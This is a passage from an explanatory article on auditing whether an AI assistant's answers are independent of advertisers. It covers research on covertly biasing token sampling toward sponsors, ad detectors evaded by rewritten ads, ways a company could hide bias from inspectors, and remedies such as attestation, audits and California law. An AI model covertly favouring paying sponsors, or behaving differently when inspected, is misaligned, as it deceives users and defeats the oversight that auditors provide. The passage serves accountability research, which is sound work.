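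Even a product mention can be hard to trace to a payment. Lin and colleagues designed a system that leaves both the model and its input unchanged. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then drawing one. Their software changes those probabilities just before the draw, so that tokens continuing an advertiser's keyword have the probability

P′(v) ∝ P(v) × exp(b)

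With b = 1, a token with a 10% chance of coming next would rise to about 23%. The software waits until the model starts writing a keyword by itself, pushes it to finish the keyword, and then stops pushing. In one example, the sponsor is ProWritingAid, a grammar checker, and the user asks how to improve analytical writing. An inspector who checked only the model and its input would find nothing. The software that draws the tokens is therefore a sixth channel that an inspection has to cover.

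*Token-Level Advertising* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which advertisers can influence every token of an answer. Each advertiser has its own next-token probabilities, and the system samples from a mixture of them. No single sentence is the ad, so there is no obvious passage to label. The researchers have tested the system only in simulation.

Advertiser influence does not necessarily make an answer seem worse. *NaiAD* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a dataset of 58,999 answers with ads written into them, and reports that models using this data improved on measures of value to both users and advertisers. These are all research designs, and there is no evidence that ChatGPT uses any of them.

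Software can detect some ads woven into AI assistants' answers. In *Detecting RAG Advertisements Across Advertising Styles*, Heineking, Pertsch and colleagues (2026) trained detectors on answers from services such as Copilot and Perplexity. Other researchers had used language models to insert ads into some of these answers. Heineking and colleagues then had the ads rewritten in different styles to evade detection. Their best detectors remained largely reliable, but those light enough to run on a phone or laptop did not.

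This is encouraging, but the detectors look for patterns in the wording, and a covert ad may only name a product as one option among several. If payment moved a mattress into third place on a list, the sentence about it could be identical to the one the model would have written without payment.

A company could make checking easier by separating ad placement from answer writing. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026) describes a design in which the model writes an answer without ads, and separate software then places ready-made ads between its sentences without changing the sentences or their order. If the company saved the original answer, an auditor could remove the ads and check that the rest matched. A match would show that inserting the ads had not altered the answer, but the original could still reflect a bias from training.

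### Inspecting the software and proving that it ran

Inspecting the software from inside can provide evidence that answers can't. Security engineers have a name, noninterference, for the property that a firewall should have. If y is the answer, c the conversation, and a and a′ any two sets of advertising records, noninterference means that

P(y | c, a) = P(y | c, a′)

for every conversation and every pair of records. Outside tests can check this only for the cases they happen to sample. An inspector can trace the data instead, by listing every database that the answer software can read and every program that can write to those databases. If no path leads from the advertising records to the answers, the equation holds for untested cases too.

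ChatGPT has some legitimate paths from ads to the model, such as the button for sharing an ad with it, so the inspector would have to confirm that each one does only what OpenAI describes. The inspection also has to include the systems that prepare training data and rewards. Nobody can yet read the billions of numbers in a model reliably enough to rule out a learned preference for a brand. A data trace would also miss a manager who chose which model to release after looking at a chart of ad income.

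An inspection covers only the software that the inspector saw, but the company can use cryptography to show that it is still running that version. It publishes a fingerprint of the approved software and model, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. In a process called remote attestation, some processors can calculate the fingerprint of whatever they have loaded and sign it with a key that the chip's maker built in. An auditor or a user's app can then compare the signed fingerprint with the published one.

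If ordinary users' apps made this check on every request, the company couldn't secretly run one program for auditors and another for everyone else. It could still write a single program that treated them differently, but the inspector might find that in the code. Every update would also produce a new fingerprint, so auditors would know when to test again. However, the fingerprint has to cover the system prompt and the token-sampling software as well as the model, and everyone has to trust the chip maker.

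A company could use a zero-knowledge proof to prove mathematically that a particular model produced an answer, without revealing the model, so outsiders wouldn't have to take the company's word for it. Producing such proofs for models as large as ChatGPT's still takes far too much computation for everyday use.

Neither technique can show that the approved model is neutral. A model trained on ad income would have a valid fingerprint like any other.

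### Separate staff, whistleblowers and surprise tests

A company can also keep the people apart, as newspapers do with reporters and advertising sales staff. OpenAI could deny its ads team access to training systems and avoid tying the bonuses of people who train models to ad income. An auditor can check access permissions and pay rules fairly easily. These rules reduce the opportunity and motive for favouritism, but they don't show whether the model's answers favour advertisers.

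Internal firewalls can weaken over time. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's search team had worked independently for years, with its own chief executive, but by 2019 it answered to the head of the retail business. Its members had objected that ranking by profit went against Amazon's principle of putting customers first. An auditor should check every year who reports to whom.

The public learned of that dispute because people who had worked on the project talked to a reporter. Whistleblowers can reveal motives and informal decisions that don't appear in any log, so protecting them matters most for the staff channel. But a lack of complaints is weak evidence of a firewall, since only a few people may know about a problem, and a bias that training produced by accident may go unnoticed.

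Surprise tests help detect changes over time. If each monthly test had a 10% chance of catching a hidden bias, and the results were independent, a year of testing would have a 72% chance of catching it at least once. The company would also find it harder to prepare for a test whose date and questions it didn't know. But repeating a test doesn't help if the test has no chance of detecting the bias.

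### Reasonable assurance instead of proof

An independent assurance report would combine these kinds of evidence. The company makes a written claim, for example that no advertising data enters the chat model's input or training. An outside firm then examines whether the company's controls could keep that claim true and whether they worked throughout a stated period. It might sample changes to the reward signals and check that the right person approved each one. If the firm checks 60 changes and finds no failures, the rule of three implies that up to about 5% of all changes could still have gone through without approval.

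A report with such gaps can arguably still verify something, since people already accept similar gaps in financial audits. Accountants check a sample of a company's transactions and offer "reasonable assurance", not proof, that its accounts contain no material misstatement, meaning no error large enough to affect a reader's decisions. Investors still prefer audited accounts to unaudited ones, even though auditors approved the accounts of Enron and Wirecard for years before both companies collapsed in fraud scandals.

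An audit can be useful without being conclusive, but financial auditors have advantages that an auditor of ChatGPT lacks. They work to detailed accounting standards, have a legal right to see the books, and can ask a bank to confirm a balance. There is no agreed standard for how large a bias towards advertisers would be material, or for which training signals count as advertising. An AI auditor could seek outside confirmation by asking large advertisers what OpenAI's sales staff had promised them. The auditor would also need to run its own tests of the answers, because controls that look sound on paper can still miss a bias from training.

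### California's auditor law and the White House accord

On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two bills on outside audits of AI, but neither requires an audit of answer independence. According to CIO Dive, SB 813 sets out how independent organisations can assess whether AI systems comply with state law, and AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors but doesn't require any company to hire one. From January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out a "covered AI audit", which the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) defines as an audit of controls that are "necessary for compliance with state law". An advertising firewall would qualify only if some other California law made it necessary. A lawyer might argue that the state's ban on false advertising makes a firewall necessary for a company that promises independent answers,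 but AB 1405 doesn't make that connection. Its only mention of advertising is a requirement that auditors put their registration numbers in their own ads.

The law's standards would still suit an audit of ChatGPT. Auditors may not have financial interests that would compromise their independence, although they may accept a reasonable fee from the company under audit. They may not evaluate their own work. Their reports must describe any important gaps in the evidence or access they had, so an auditor that never saw the training data would have to say so. But the report goes to the company, and the law doesn't require anyone to publish it. The law's whistleblower protection covers employees of an auditor who report its misconduct, but not the AI company's staff.

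California may eventually require AI audits. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, told MLex (2026) that the two laws were a first step towards such a requirement, and that she expected 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House accord, a voluntary agreement, on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord isn't a law and doesn't set a common testing method or appoint a common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

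The accord text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) calls for controls in "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats" and for models not to hack other systems. It does not name advertising as a risk, but the word "like" would allow a company to add its advertising firewall voluntarily.

Even then, the accord's standard would be poorly suited to testing whether answers are independent of advertisers. Its general aim is that each company's technology "behaves as intended", and the outside auditor checks whether the controls work as intended. A model that favoured sponsors by design would meet that standard. To test independence, the auditor would have to compare the model's behaviour with what the company had promised users. The signatories, which include OpenAI and Google, have agreed to meet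 to set common standards, which could include such a test. Microsoft, which shows ads in Copilot, did not sign.
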